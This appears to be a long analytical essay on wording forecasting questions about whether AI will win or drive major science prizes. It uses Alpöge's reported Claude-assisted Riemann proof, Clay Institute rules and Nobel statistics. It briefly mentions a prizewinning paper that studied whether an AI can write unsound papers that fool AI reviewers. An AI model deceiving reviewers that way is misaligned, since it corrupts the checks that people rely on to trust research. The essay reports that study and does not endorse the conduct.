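### How Alpöge divides the credit

Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, by his account, he steered the research towards a promising approach. Claude supplied important ideas for combining existing methods into a new argument, some from areas he does not fully understand. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the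 mathematics around it.

This is good evidence that Claude did a large part of the creative work, because Alpöge had reason to claim more credit for himself and didn't. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and his account makes its product look impressive. Outsiders would need the records of his sessions with Claude to check his account.

The Lean and Mathlib communities assigned credit differently, calling the result "Alpöge's proof" in their statement and congratulating only him. They were certifying the mathematics and did not need to investigate who had contributed each idea.

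This case supports the discovery reading, in which people win a prize for a finding that an AI made, more strongly than AlphaFold does, but it is still not clear-cut. Stefan Hell's objection that a discoverer must see why a result matters is weak here, because mathematicians had known for more than a century why a proof would matter. But a human chose the problem and the direction. Alpöge's account would satisfy a criterion that required a substantial contribution from AI, but it would count against meeting one that required the AI to work autonomously, as Kitano's 2016 challenge did.

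The clause on earlier work could complicate the credit further. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), early reviewers say that a core idea of the proof is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures, related problems that mathematicians solved in the twentieth century, to the ordinary integers. The Institute would have to decide whether the proof "depends crucially" on particular earlier papers or only uses what every expert knows.

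There may be a second solver. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof attempt that he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* gives its length as 940 pages and attributes it to two researchers. If the gaps can be filled and a journal publishes the proof before any account of the Claude proof, the human proof would start its two-year wait first.

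### The earliest possible award dates

At the start of December 2026, the Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Bridson told BBC News that talks were continuing, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*. He said the situation had no precedent because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". In a statement on the day of the announcement, he had described it as "of historic significance" but warned that the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult".

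UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarising the BBC's report, says the Institute will consider the award once "formal verification" is complete. The phrase is easy to misread because mathematicians also use it for a check in Lean. Passing that check does not complete the Institute's own procedure, which has barely begun. On 22 November, a day after the Lean community certified the proof, the Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved".

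The BBC reported that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same certainty as the Riemann proof, although both had passed a check in Lean.

The two-year waiting period for the Riemann proof had not begun by December 2026, because no academic journal had published a full, readable account of it. The period had apparently not begun for the Navier–Stokes proof either. OpenAI released that paper itself, and no journal is mentioned in coverage up to early December. Even if a qualifying journal had published one of the proofs that month, the Institute could not have awarded a prize before December 2028.

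The wait could end slightly earlier, in the autumn of 2028, if the Institute relaxes its conditions and accepts the original releases as publications. The rule on relaxing the conditions requires grounds for thinking the solutions correct, and experts could cite the Lean checks. The last column of the table includes an assumed six months after the wait for the Institute and its committee, although the rules set no such period.

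| What starts the clock | Start | Two years end | Possible award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own release, if the Institute accepts it | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Alpöge's own release, if the Institute accepts it | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2028 | May 2029 |
| A journal paper at the start of 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 | July 2029 |
| A journal paper at the start of 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2030 | July 2030 |

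The last row is probably the most realistic. Alpöge has to understand the proof well enough to write it up, and referees will then need time to check a very long argument. At the pace of Perelman's award, a Riemann prize would come in 2034. The Institute could shorten the wait by changing its rules, but Bridson's remarks give no sign that it is in a hurry.

### Solved, by whom, and who is paid

For the Riemann hypothesis, the similar-sounding forecasts "an AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem" and "an AI-assisted proof wins a Millennium Prize" could resolve years apart, or one could resolve yes and the other no. A criterion that depends on the prize measures only who receives the money, not whether someone has solved the problem or who solved it.

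Suppose the Lean check is right and the Claude proof is correct. The Institute could still do any of the following:

| What the Institute might do | Has someone solved the problem? | Did AI do much of the work on the winning proof? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour Alpöge | Yes | Yes, by his account | Alpöge |
| Honour Alpöge and the authors of earlier work | Yes | Yes, by his account | Alpöge and the earlier authors |
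| Fail to agree on attribution | Yes | No winning proof | Nobody |
| Honour Masullo, if his proof is completed and accepted | Yes | No | Masullo |

The AI's contribution is the same in every row, so the Institute's choice would reveal little about what Claude could do in November 2026. Forecasters would also have to wait at least two years for that choice.

Tetlock and Karger avoided this problem in their survey by asking only whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. According to Alpöge's account and the Lean community's certificate, this happened in 2026. Someone could still object that the description of Claude's contribution comes from one employee, or that mathematicians have not yet fully understood the proof, but neither objection depends on whether the Institute ever pays the prize.

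A criterion based only on whether someone has solved the problem must still specify who decides. If certification by the Lean and Mathlib communities is enough, the Riemann question resolved on 21 November 2026. If the criterion is the problem's status on the Institute's website, the question was still unresolved a day later. If the Institute must find that the proof is generally accepted, the answer will depend on a confidential judgement that may not come before the end of the decade.

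## What a forecast about a prize measures

A forecasting question about the Millennium Prize can stay open for years after a computer has checked a proof. The gap between achievement and award is even wider for the Nobel, because the current rules give a committee no basis for naming an AI as a laureate and very few discoveries win each year.

### Three probabilities in one number

Three things have to happen before the named-laureate reading comes true. An AI has to make a discovery worthy of the prize (D), the rules have to come to admit an AI as a winner (R), and the committee has to choose the AI before the question's deadline (C). The probability of the award is a product:

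P(award) = P(D) × P(R, given D) × P(C, given D and R)

"Given" means the forecaster assumes the earlier events have happened. For example, a great discovery by an AI would probably make a rule change more likely, so the forecaster should estimate the chance of a rule change assuming that discovery has happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI an 80% chance of making a worthy discovery by 2050. If it does, the forecaster gives a 5% chance that the rules will change to admit an AI and, if they do, a 50% chance that the committee will choose it in time. The forecast for an AI winning the prize by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

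| Forecaster | D | R | C | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a discovery but no rule change | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Doubts AI but thinks the rules may well change | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The first forecaster, after officials start to discuss a rule change | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The first forecaster, after an AI makes the discovery | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The forecasters in the top two rows disagree about almost everything that matters for AI, yet both answer 2%. Someone who saw only that number might take either of them for a sceptic. Ross King thinks AI systems will almost certainly become good enough to win, but he could also forecast 2% without contradicting himself. The Scientific American article that quoted him noted that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible.

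A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them. A 2% forecast therefore implies only that the chance of a worthy discovery is at least 2%, which hardly anyone disputes. A 60% forecast would be much more informative because it would imply that this chance is at least 60%, provided that committees don't honour unworthy discoveries.

Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret, because they can reflect expectations about the prize's rules more than progress in AI. In the third row, talk of an amendment multiplies the forecast by five although no AI has improved. In the last row, an AI has made a Nobel-worthy discovery, but the forecast has risen by only half a percentage point.

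In reality, the officials might start talking because of what AI had achieved. A rise in the forecast would then partly reflect those achievements, but the forecast alone wouldn't show how much. On Metaculus, where forecasters predict a single date, a shift in the median doesn't show which of the three probabilities changed.

The discovery reading needs no rule change because the winners would be people, who are already eligible. If the committee were as willing to honour the people behind the AI as the AI itself, the first forecaster would put that reading at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That is twenty times the forecast for the named-laureate reading, a gap larger than most disagreements about the pace of AI.

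### Six places a year

Each of the three annual science Nobels can cover at most two works, so the awarding bodies can honour at most six works a year, or slightly more after a year in which they held a prize back. They often honour fewer. In 2026 each of the three prizes had a single citation, according to NDTV's *Nobel Prize 2026* (2026).

Suppose AI raised the number of worthy discoveries to 60 a year. At most a tenth of them could win in the year they appeared. Waiting wouldn't raise that share, because ten such years would bring 600 discoveries but at most 60 places. If the awarding bodies honoured only three works a year, at most one discovery in twenty could ever win.

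How much this matters depends on the question. If the question is whether one particular discovery will win, such as the enzyme that the invented system Heron found, the average chance is at most 10% even though every candidate deserves the prize. It matters much less if the question is whether *any* AI-made discovery will win, since more discoveries mean more candidates. If AI made 54 of the 60 and the committees didn't care who had made them, at least one would almost certainly be among the six. A question about the number of prizes would be nearly useless, because the count would stop at six whether AI made 60 worthy discoveries a year or 6,000.

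Committees also take a long time to recognize discoveries. Chemistry laureates in the decade to 2023 waited an average of 30 years, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. At that pace, a discovery made in 2027 would win in 2057, so a forecast with a 2040 deadline would depend mainly on how quickly the committee moved. Yian Yin, who studies scientific careers at Cornell University, suggests that waits may be growing because breakthroughs are becoming more common while the number of awards stays the same. If he is right, AI could lengthen the wait by adding to the number of breakthroughs. Yaghi told Grove that he does not expect AI to shorten the wait much.

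### Discoveries that prizes miss

The shortage of places is much older than AI. The American sociologist Robert Merton called it the problem of the "41st chair" in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), because the French Academy has only 40 seats. Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust are among the writers who never got one. Merton's list of scientists without a Nobel includes Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, whose group showed that genes are made of DNA.

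Merton accepted that judges sometimes choose badly, but blamed most omissions on the fixed number of places. His evidence is a list of famous names, which shows that prizes miss great work but not how often. He also saw that the standard for winning depends on the competition, so work that loses in a strong period can be far better than work that won in a weak one.

Using a Nobel as a threshold for significance is a problem because the threshold would rise as AI improved. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow an awarding body to withhold a prize in a poor year, but have no provision for extra prizes in a good one. Yaghi already expects the standard to change. He told Grove that chemists had worked in a world of scarcity, where one new material with a magnificent property could open up a field and win a Nobel. He thinks AI will produce many such materials, and that future winners will be people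 who greatly change society. An AI could then match the laboratory work behind the 2025 chemistry prize many times over without anyone winning a Nobel for it.

Some fields also win far more often than others. Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack (2020), in *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, studied the 69 physics, chemistry and medicine prizes from 1995 to 2017. They chose one key paper for each laureate, usually the most cited one that the Nobel website listed as background to the prize, and located it on a map that divides 63 million publications into 114 domains. Each prize counted as one point, split among its laureates' papers.

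Only 36 of the 114 domains had any part of a prize. Five domains took 52.4% of the points while producing 10.2% of the papers:

| Domain | Share of the 69 prizes |
|---|---|
| Particle physics | 14.0% |
| Cell biology | 12.1% |
| Atomic physics | 10.9% |
| Neuroscience | 10.1% |
| Molecular chemistry | 5.3% |

Oncology, cardiology, virology, plant science and geoscience had none. Ioannidis and colleagues don't claim that this was unfair. Some of the 114 domains, such as medieval studies, have little to do with the three prizes, and one paper can represent a laureate's work badly. But the pattern was similar across all 40,819 papers that the laureates had published, so the choice of key papers probably doesn't explain the clustering. The study ends in 2017, before the prizes for neural networks and AlphaFold.

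For each key paper, Ioannidis and colleagues also counted the papers that appeared within a year of it and were later cited more. The median was 435. Citations are a crude measure of importance, partly because researchers in some fields cite far more than those in others, but the median at least suggests that the committees had plenty of other candidates.

Forecasts about AI therefore depend on which fields developers apply their systems to. Sam Rodriques expects the first Nobel-worthy AI discovery to come in materials science or in the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's. In the study, the materials domain received one point in 23 years, although neighbouring domains such as carbon science and nanochemistry added a few more. Neuroscience received seven, but the clinical domain of neurology and neurosurgery received none. An AI discovery that explained Parkinson's might have a much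 better chance of a prize than one that only provided a treatment, even if the explanation led to no cure.

The three-person limit may bias the choice further. According to Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*, Ioannidis suggests that the limit could skew which research gets attention if a committee can't single out three people responsible for a result. A discovery by a large laboratory and its AI systems could easily be hard to credit to three people.

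Other fields have no Nobel. Alfred Nobel's will fixed the categories in 1895 and left out mathematics, so the Riemann proof, perhaps the most impressive result of 2026 to involve AI, has no obvious category. The Academy can interpret the categories broadly, however, as it did in 2024 when it awarded the physics prize for work on neural networks.

Prizes outside the Nobel system only partly fill the gap. In *The missing Nobels*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 international science prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. They divided the awards made in each field from 2015 to 2024 by the number of research academics in that field at the top 150 US universities. Computer scientists received about 1.4 awards a year per thousand academics, roughly a quarter of the rate in physics. None of the 99 prizes is specific to AI, though the Turing Award covers it as part of computing.

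The ranking also suggests that if AI opened up a new field, discoveries there would have to compete under the rules of older fields or wait for a prize of their own. In the examples Agarwal and colleagues give, even the quickest field-specific prize came about a decade after the field had formed.

### Refused prizes, secret discoveries and lobbying

A badly worded forecast question can be unclear even after a committee has chosen a winner, because the winner may refuse the prize. Jean-Paul Sartre refused the 1964 literature prize, but the Nobel Foundation still lists him as a laureate. §9 provides only that the money from a refused prize goes back into the foundation's funds. Grigori Perelman also turned down his Millennium Prize after it was announced.

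Hitler barred three German scientists, Richard Kuhn, Adolf Butenandt and Gerhard Domagk, from accepting their Nobels. They later got the diplomas and medals but never the money. If a forecast's criterion requires someone to "receive" a Nobel, these three could have met it on the day of the announcement, years later when they got their medals, or never, because they didn't get the money.

Researchers might refuse a prize for a finding if they believed an AI deserved the credit. Their refusal wouldn't be evidence of how good the science was or what part the AI played in it, so it makes sense for a forecast to count the prize's announcement rather than its acceptance.

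Forecasters can lose more information when a company never puts its discovery forward. OpenAI's decision not to claim the Millennium Prize may make little difference, because the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't take claims. A Nobel committee depends much more on what others send it. The Nobel statutes say that nominators should supply the publications that support their case (§8) and that a written work must be public in some form before it can be considered (§3).

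Suppose an AI designs a catalyst that halves the cost of making fertiliser, and its owner keeps the recipe secret. The owner could earn far more than the 12 million kronor (about $1.2 million) that came with each Nobel Prize in 2026 (CityNews, *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners*, 2026). The AI would have done prize-quality work, but a forecasting question about prizes would still resolve no.

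A company or scientist could also publish the discovery and hide the AI's part in it. The committee would honour the scientist, and forecasters would wrongly conclude that the discovery reading had not come true. This could happen even without deception. Merton, drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, found that famous scientists tend to get too much of the credit for joint work. One laureate told of a man who had an idea but couldn't find anyone to test it. Others later did the experiment and won the Nobel, and the man became "a footnote". An AI that suggests an idea to a famous laboratory could go uncredited in much the same way.

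An AI company often has the opposite incentive, because a Nobel for something its system found would be excellent advertising. It may exaggerate the AI's part, and a question could then resolve yes based on a press release. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, since any one question will usually depend on a single case.

Companies might also lobby for a prize. Agarwal and colleagues cite historical studies which found that politics and networks of nominators influenced Nobel choices in the twentieth century. Campaigns and exchanges of favours may still matter, but the relevant archives are closed. Open pressure doesn't always work. Donald Trump has wanted the Peace Prize for years, but in October 2026 the Norwegian committee gave it to Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief whose commission's findings on Gaza he had rejected. This is only weak evidence about the science prizes,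 where a different body decides and a campaign could be much quieter.

A developer could distort the measure without approaching a committee. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people change their behaviour once a measure becomes a target, and Kitano's challenge explicitly made the Nobel a target. A laboratory that wanted the prize above all would have reason to direct its AI towards cell biology rather than cancer treatment, regardless of which would do more good. The resulting Nobel would be deserved, but it would make the AI seem more capable in the rest of science than it was.

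### The case for prizes

Most of these problems make a "no" hard to interpret but affect a "yes" much less. Merton thought the Nobel had kept its prestige because committees had very rarely honoured poor work by mistake. He gave no count and was writing in 1968, but the rules still favour caution. A committee can leave places unfilled if no candidate is good enough, and competition for a fixed number of places makes it harder for weak work to win.

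Some more illustrative arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a sceptic sees only a 10% chance that an AI will make a worthy discovery before the deadline. If one does, the chance of a named-laureate award is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, as before. If none does, the sceptic allows a 0.05% chance that a committee will honour an AI by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives these results:

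| What happens by the deadline | Sceptic's revised probability of a worthy AI discovery |
|---|---|
| A committee names an AI as a laureate | 85% |
| No committee does | 9.8% |

The award would persuade the sceptic, but its absence would barely change the sceptic's estimate. The discovery reading needs no rule change, and on the same assumptions an award would follow a worthy discovery half the time. Under that reading, the absence of an award would lower the sceptic's estimate from 10% to about 5%. The absence is therefore uninformative under the first reading mainly because the rules exclude AI, and forecasters can avoid much of that problem by using the discovery reading.

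The judges also add information that forecasters couldn't easily get from public data. Nobel and Turing laureates are rarely among the top 1% most-cited researchers in their fields, as Agarwal and colleagues confirmed in their own data, so a forecaster who relied on citation counts would often pick different winners. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that prizewinners stand out for combining ideas in unusually innovative ways.

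Judges who are independent of AI developers may still favor some countries. For prizes with a national awarding body, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many winners would come from the home country if winners were based where each field's 1,000 most-cited researchers are. They expected 336 and found 471, an excess of 40%. Researchers in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan received 1.8% of all the awards but made up 4.2% of the most-cited group. These gaps suggest that an AI discovery made in Beijing might wait longer for a prize than an equally good one made in Boston, though they don't prove unfairness, because citations have biases of their own.

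An AI developer has far less control over a prize than over a milestone of its own, although some Breakthrough Prize judges also work for one. With its own milestone, a developer can choose which test to report, announce the result on a convenient day and switch to another test if a rival does better. None of this is possible with a Nobel, because the committee decides what counts as important and compares the AI's discovery with the best human work in the field.

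## Wordings that depend on a real award

The phrase "the person who" prevents an AI from winning a Nobel, but a forecaster can still rely on a prize committee by asking about an event that the current rules allow, as the five model criteria below do. The question writer chooses the deadline for each, and the "listed prizes" are the three science Nobels, the Fields Medal, the Turing Award, the Breakthrough Prize and the Millennium Prize.

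### A prize for a finding credited mainly to an AI

> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, a listed prize goes to people or an organisation for a particular finding, and the awarding body credits that finding mainly to an AI system in its citation or background paper. "Mainly" means the awarding body attributes a decisive step to the AI and no equally important step to a person. Choosing the research question and checking the answer do not count as steps. This question also resolves yes if an AI system wins a listed prize by the deadline.

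This wording turns the discovery reading into a criterion. The committee, an independent body, decides whether the finding is important enough and also provides the evidence about the AI's part. Without the last sentence, the question would absurdly resolve no if a rule change let an AI win outright.

The difficult word is "mainly", and mathematicians faced the same problem in the 1980s. The Fredkin Foundation offered the Leibniz Prize for a "substantial" theorem in which the computer played a "major role", according to the American Mathematical Society's page *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*. The computer could not be a "mere auxiliary". It would qualify by contributing new techniques, original definitions or suggestions for interesting intermediate results, though the rules described its role as hard to define precisely. A Leibniz committee could have studied the proof, but a forecaster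 may have only a few paragraphs from the prize committee in Stockholm, so the model text relies on which step those paragraphs present as decisive.

Percentages look like a more exact alternative, but Nobel committees don't publish estimates of how much AI contributed. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an online conference for research done mostly by AI. For each of four stages, from hypothesis to manuscript, authors had to place the AI's contribution in one of four bands, the highest being 95% or more. In 14.9% of the accepted papers, they chose the highest band for every stage, though these are their own estimates.

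This criterion will probably resolve "no" too often. A background paper has to explain why the human winners deserve the prize, so its writer has a reason to treat something the winners did as the decisive step. According to 유, David MacMillan, who shared the 2021 chemistry prize, said in Seoul that what matters is whether a scientist has understood AI better and used it safely to solve a hard problem. A committee that agreed could give a prize for a finding made almost entirely by an AI and write mostly about the person who used it.

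### A prize to the makers of a system for what it found

> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, a listed prize goes to at least one maker of Heron, and the citation or background paper gives one of Heron's findings as a reason for the award. A maker is the developer or anyone the developer had publicly named as a contributor to the system. An award for Heron's design, or for its usefulness to other researchers, does not count. "Heron" includes any later version the developer describes as its successor.

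A question about one named system is easier to research and resolve than one about AI in general. The AlphaFold question on Metaculus worked well for this reason, but it tested the builder reading. The wording here also requires the system to have found something.

A prize from 2026 shows why the third sentence is needed. Mount Sinai (2026) announced that a team led by one of its scientists had won the $1 million Alzheimer's Insights AI Prize for developing Biomni-AD, an AI "co-scientist" meant to speed up the analysis of biomedical data. It was one of two grand prize winners from more than 180 submissions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford’s Biomni-AD team wins $1 million prize for Alzheimer’s research tool* (2026). The judges honoured a tool, and the announcement does not cite any finding about Alzheimer's disease as the reason, but newspapers could easily describe this as a prize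 for an AI that does science.

A question that requires the makers to win *for the finding* can also give the wrong answer. In the invented Heron case, the engineers win a Nobel for the system's design, and Ana Ruiz wins another for the enzyme Heron identified. Both the builder reading and the discovery reading come true, but the question resolves no because nobody who built Heron won for the enzyme.

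Its other weakness is that a prize may come long after the model has been retired. Recent chemistry laureates waited 30 years on average for their prize, while a developer may retire a model within two years. The clause on successors helps if the developer continues the same product line, but not if the company closes or a rival's system makes the next great discovery.

### A collaboration award that lists an AI system

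> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, the body that awards a listed prize publishes a list of honoured contributors that names an AI system. The list must identify the system as an AI and still include it one year after the announcement. An AI listed only as equipment, software or a source of data does not count.

This criterion comes closest of the five to the named-laureate reading, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much the AI contributed. The Breakthrough Prize is the obvious candidate because it has already honoured teams of more than a thousand people. The year's delay gives the foundation time to remove a hoax or a mistake.

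But the answer would depend more on authorship policy than on what the AI did. A collaboration with 13,000 members could easily add an AI to its author list for publicity, and the question would resolve yes even if the system had only tidied up the references. Publishers' bans on AI authors could also keep a system off the list even if it had planned the whole experiment.

The Agents4Science conference also shows that two records of the same award can conflict. In the organisers' article, Bianchi and colleagues report that all 48 accepted papers had an AI model as first author. The conference website lists only human names for the three papers that won best-paper awards (Agents4Science, 2025). Further down the page, one paper's authors include "AI Agent" and another's include "CHAC AI", while "Denario Astropilotai", apparently also an AI system, could pass for a person. A forecaster would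 conclude from the website that no AI was among the winning authors, and the opposite from the organisers' article.

### An official act short of an award

> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, the body that awards a listed prize publishes a new rule or formal decision on whether an AI system can win it, or on checking that candidates are human. The text must mention AI or machines. Remarks by officials, rules on authorship and endorsements of another organisation's statement do not count.

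A committee could do this next year, without waiting for a great discovery or a prize season. The idea comes from Kitano, who told Observer that an internal check on whether a candidate is human would be a win for his challenge. The model text requires publication because outsiders might not learn of an internal check for 50 years.

The second sentence excludes changes that have nothing to do with AI. For example, the Chern Medal is already open only to "natural persons", and the International Mathematical Union could copy that phrase into the Fields Medal rules to keep out companies. The third sentence excludes several 2026 events that a trader might have cited, including the officials' remarks in Seoul, the union's endorsement of the Leiden declaration and Martin Bridson's comment that the Millennium Prize rules come from a "pre-AI era".

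A yes on this question would reveal little about science, because a committee might act in response to a real discovery, a hoax or legal caution. Either a ban on AI winners or an invitation to them would count as a yes, so someone who cares about the difference would need two questions. The criterion is more useful alongside a forecast on the named-laureate reading, which requires estimating three probabilities, including the chance of a rule change.

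### A prize created for AI scientists

> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, an organisation awards a prize whose published rules reserve it for findings made mainly by AI systems. The rules must require a finding good enough to be a serious candidate for one of the listed prizes. At least three people must choose the winner, and none of them may work for or own shares in the developer of the winning system.

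People have given prizes for machine-made results for more than twenty years, so this question would already have an answer without the second sentence.

| Prize | What it honours | Who judges | What winners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz Prize (1980s) | A substantial theorem in which a computer played a major role | A committee appointed by the American Mathematical Society | No winner on record |
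| Humies (since 2004) | Published results of evolutionary computation that rival human work | Six named researchers for 2027 | A share of $10,000 a year |
| Agents4Science best papers (2025) | Papers with an AI as the main contributor | The organisers, using reviews by AI systems and human experts | Computing credit |

The Humies, a competition for results produced by evolutionary computation, have the most careful rules. Evolutionary computation generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and changes and recombines them over many generations. SIGEVO, the computer science group whose annual conference hosts the competition, describes the winning results as "generated automatically by computers", but the prize money goes to the human authors. An entry can qualify by being a patentable invention, by being published as a new scientific result in a peer-reviewed journal, by beating the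 latest human solution to a problem of "indisputable difficulty", or by winning a regulated contest against humans. It can't qualify solely on the opinion of its authors, their institution or their close associates. Judges with close ties to a finalist step aside.

Agents4Science relied much more on machines. Three AI reviewers scored 253 complete submissions, and human experts saw only the 79 with the highest average scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their good results. One of the three prizewinning papers investigated whether an AI can write unsound papers that fool AI reviewers. For these reasons, the model text requires people to choose the winner.

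Neither prize has a significance threshold close to a Nobel's. The Leibniz Prize had one: its rules asked for a result that would be a candidate for one of the society's established prizes "or even a Fields Medal", and the model text borrows that idea. The foundation's support ended without any recorded winner, and the society has no plans for further awards. A demanding new prize could end the same way. If the prize were lenient, an AI company could fund it, write impressive rules and find three sympathetic professors to apply them generously.

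Several other awards sound relevant but honour something else. The AI for Science workshop's *AI Scientist Competition* (2026) assessed entries on criteria such as the feasibility of their algorithms and how much of the discovery process they covered, so a well-designed system could score highly without a major finding. The University of Chicago's *Inaugural Margot and Tom Pritzker Prize for AI in Science Research Excellence* (2025) describes a prize for contributions that advance AI and science together.

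### Details to settle in advance

An author should first name the prizes and their categories, because "a Nobel Prize" could include literature or the economics prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute can also make a small award, from separate funds, for a counterexample that leaves a revised form of a Millennium problem open. Under its rules this is a "non-Prize award", so a question about the Millennium Prize should exclude it.

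The criterion then needs to specify the evidence for the AI's part. The citation alone is too short. The 2024 chemistry citation, for example, honoured AlphaFold's makers without naming AlphaFold. The background paper is better, but not every awarding body has to publish one. The Clay rules mention a prize citation and nothing longer, and the Institute can release its secret deliberations early only if both of its boards agree. For such prizes, the criterion's author could accept the paper that won the award instead. That would settle more cases, but the evidence would come from people who may work for the AI's developer.

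The date of the finding suits forecasters who want to measure only AI progress, because the date of the award also depends on how quickly the committee acts. A good compromise is to set a deadline for each, for example by requiring that the AI's finding be public by the end of 2030 and win the prize by the end of 2045. The question then has to stay open for fifteen years after the period it is about. It also needs to define the date of the award, since the Clay Institute has up to 90 days to deliver a prize after notifying the winner. The day of the public announcement is the easiest to check.

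If several people share a prize, one qualifying share should be enough. This could matter for the Navier–Stokes problem as well as the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he also posted a 79-page paper with Tristan Buckmaster in which they claim that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. The Institute may therefore have to compare that paper with OpenAI's solution, and whoever writes a question about a named system would have to specify which system they mean.

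If a winner refuses the prize after it is announced, the question should still resolve yes. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* (roughly, "Nobody wants the most famous million-dollar prizes in mathematics"), Port recalls that Perelman turned down his million partly because the Institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. If a winner refused because an AI had gone unrecognised, the award would still have happened. OpenAI's statement that it will not seek the prize is different, because there is no award yet to refuse. If the Institute respected the company's wishes and honoured nobody, the question should resolve no.

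Prizes also change over time. A new name shouldn't matter if the same body, or its legal successor, gives the prize for the same kind of work. If the prize ends, as the Leibniz Prize did, the question should resolve no at the deadline unless an earlier award had met the criterion. Rule changes are harder. The organisers of the Humies replaced their eight criteria with four in 2026, so a question that referred only to "the Humies criteria" would have changed meaning while it was open. An author can avoid this by copying the important definitions into the question on the day it opens.

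### The five wordings on three cases

The table ignores deadlines and counts every prize in it as a listed prize. For the question about makers, the named system is the Boltzmann machine in physics, AlphaFold in chemistry and Claude for the Riemann hypothesis. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the Clay Institute gives Alpöge the whole prize and mentions Claude in the citation.

| Wording | 2024 physics prize | 2024 chemistry prize | Future Millennium Prize for the Riemann proof |
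|---|---|---|---|
| Finding credited mainly to an AI | No | Probably not | Depends on the citation |
| Makers honoured for what their system found | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI on a list of contributors | No | No | Probably not |
| Official act on AI eligibility | No | No | Depends on how the Institute decides |
| Prize created for AI scientists | No | No | No |

The physics prize fails every test because the Academy honoured methods that people had invented. The chemistry prize is less certain under the first wording. The background paper's phrase about a breakthrough of artificial intelligence somewhat supports a yes, but it most likely refers to AlphaFold 2's design, which the paper credits to people. Someone who counted Baker's program Rosetta as an AI could also argue for a yes from the protein Top7, but under the model text, the human decision to look for a new fold would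 count as choosing the question.

The answer for chemistry is the same under the second wording, for the simpler reason that AlphaFold's makers did not win for a particular structure it had predicted. The case for a yes would be stronger if the question were about Rosetta, since Baker made the program and won his half of the prize partly for Top7.

For the Riemann proof, the first wording depends on whether the Institute presents Alpöge's choice of approach as being as important as what Claude did. Alpöge chose to work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and he warned that his own summary of some of Claude's steps "might make zero sense". Other mathematicians have described the division of labour very differently. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human was about to find the proof, while Nestor Guillen of New York University thought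 the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026). In International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

A citation "for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with the assistance of Claude" would resolve the question no, while one that credited Claude with the decisive argument would probably resolve it yes. If the criterion accepted the winning paper as evidence, the outcome would depend on how Alpöge writes up a proof he is still learning to understand. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution would be an easier case. According to Port, the company's mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise, and the agents needed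 88 hours.

The makers wording probably fails because Alpöge used Claude, and working for Anthropic doesn't make him one of Claude's makers. The verdict would change if Anthropic had publicly named him as a contributor to the model, or if the Institute decided that a company could count as a "person" under its rules and honoured Anthropic.

Under the third wording, a mention of Claude in the citation would not be enough, because it would not make Claude one of those the Institute was honouring. The Institute's rules do not forbid it from publishing a list of solvers that includes Claude, but it has no tradition of naming whole teams.

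The fourth wording is the only one that could resolve yes before anyone wins. If the Institute's talks about the Riemann prize led it to publish a rule on AI, the question would resolve yes that day, even if the rule left Alpöge without a prize.

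## Wordings that ask a panel to judge prize quality

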